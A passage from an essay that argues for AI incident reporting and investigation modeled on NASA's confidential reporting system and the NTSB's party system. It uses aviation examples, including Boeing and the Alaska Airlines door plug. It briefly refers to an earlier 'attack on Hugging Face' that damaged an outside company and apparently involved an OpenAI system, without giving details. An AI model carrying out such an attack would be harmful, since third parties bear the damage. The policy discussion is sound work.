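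One collects confidential reports of hazards and near misses. As TinyFish describes it, pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before the aviation regulator can see them and gives each pilot proof of filing. A pilot who reports a mistake promptly can often avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI version could encourage engineers to report events such as the first message board. It would not replace an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, in which an outside company suffered damage.

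The other institution is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes independently of the regulator. It can compel evidence, determines the probable cause and recommends improvements, but it can't fine anyone. Its staff depend on outside experts. Through the "party system", the board invites the manufacturer, the airline and others with relevant technical knowledge to join the fact-finding under its direction. Lawyers, insurers and claimants' representatives may not take part. The parties can propose conclusions, but only the board decides the probable cause.

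In July 2026, such a system could have put OpenAI's and Hugging Face's engineers on one team led by an independent investigator. The engineers could have compared server names, credentials and transcripts directly, and the investigator could have questioned OpenAI's on-call staff. This arrangement would also suit the pharmacy case, because the developer, the vendor and the pharmacy each had part of the evidence and needed to work together to test the finished assistant.

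The NTSB's party system gives manufacturers influence over an investigation that may embarrass them, but excludes victims' experts. This is a serious objection, particularly when few people outside a company understand its product. The NTSB can punish a party that breaks its rules. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information from an investigation after the company disclosed details to journalists. Victims can use much of the board's factual evidence in a claim for damages, but a US court will not admit its conclusions about the cause. Excluding those conclusions makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it means victims have to prove the cause again.

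An AI board modeled on the NTSB would also need a narrower remit. The NTSB can investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States because crashes are fairly rare and hard to miss. Nobody could investigate every wrong answer from a chatbot used by millions of people. A board could take the most serious incidents and a sample of smaller ones, but it might never investigate the father's case.

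Even a powerful board can't recover evidence that nobody kept. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The NTSB found that four bolts were missing, but Boeing could find no record of its staff removing the panel at the factory. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and it had recorded over the incident before anyone switched it off. Four months later, Congress passed a law requiring passenger aircraft to carry recorders that store 25 hours.
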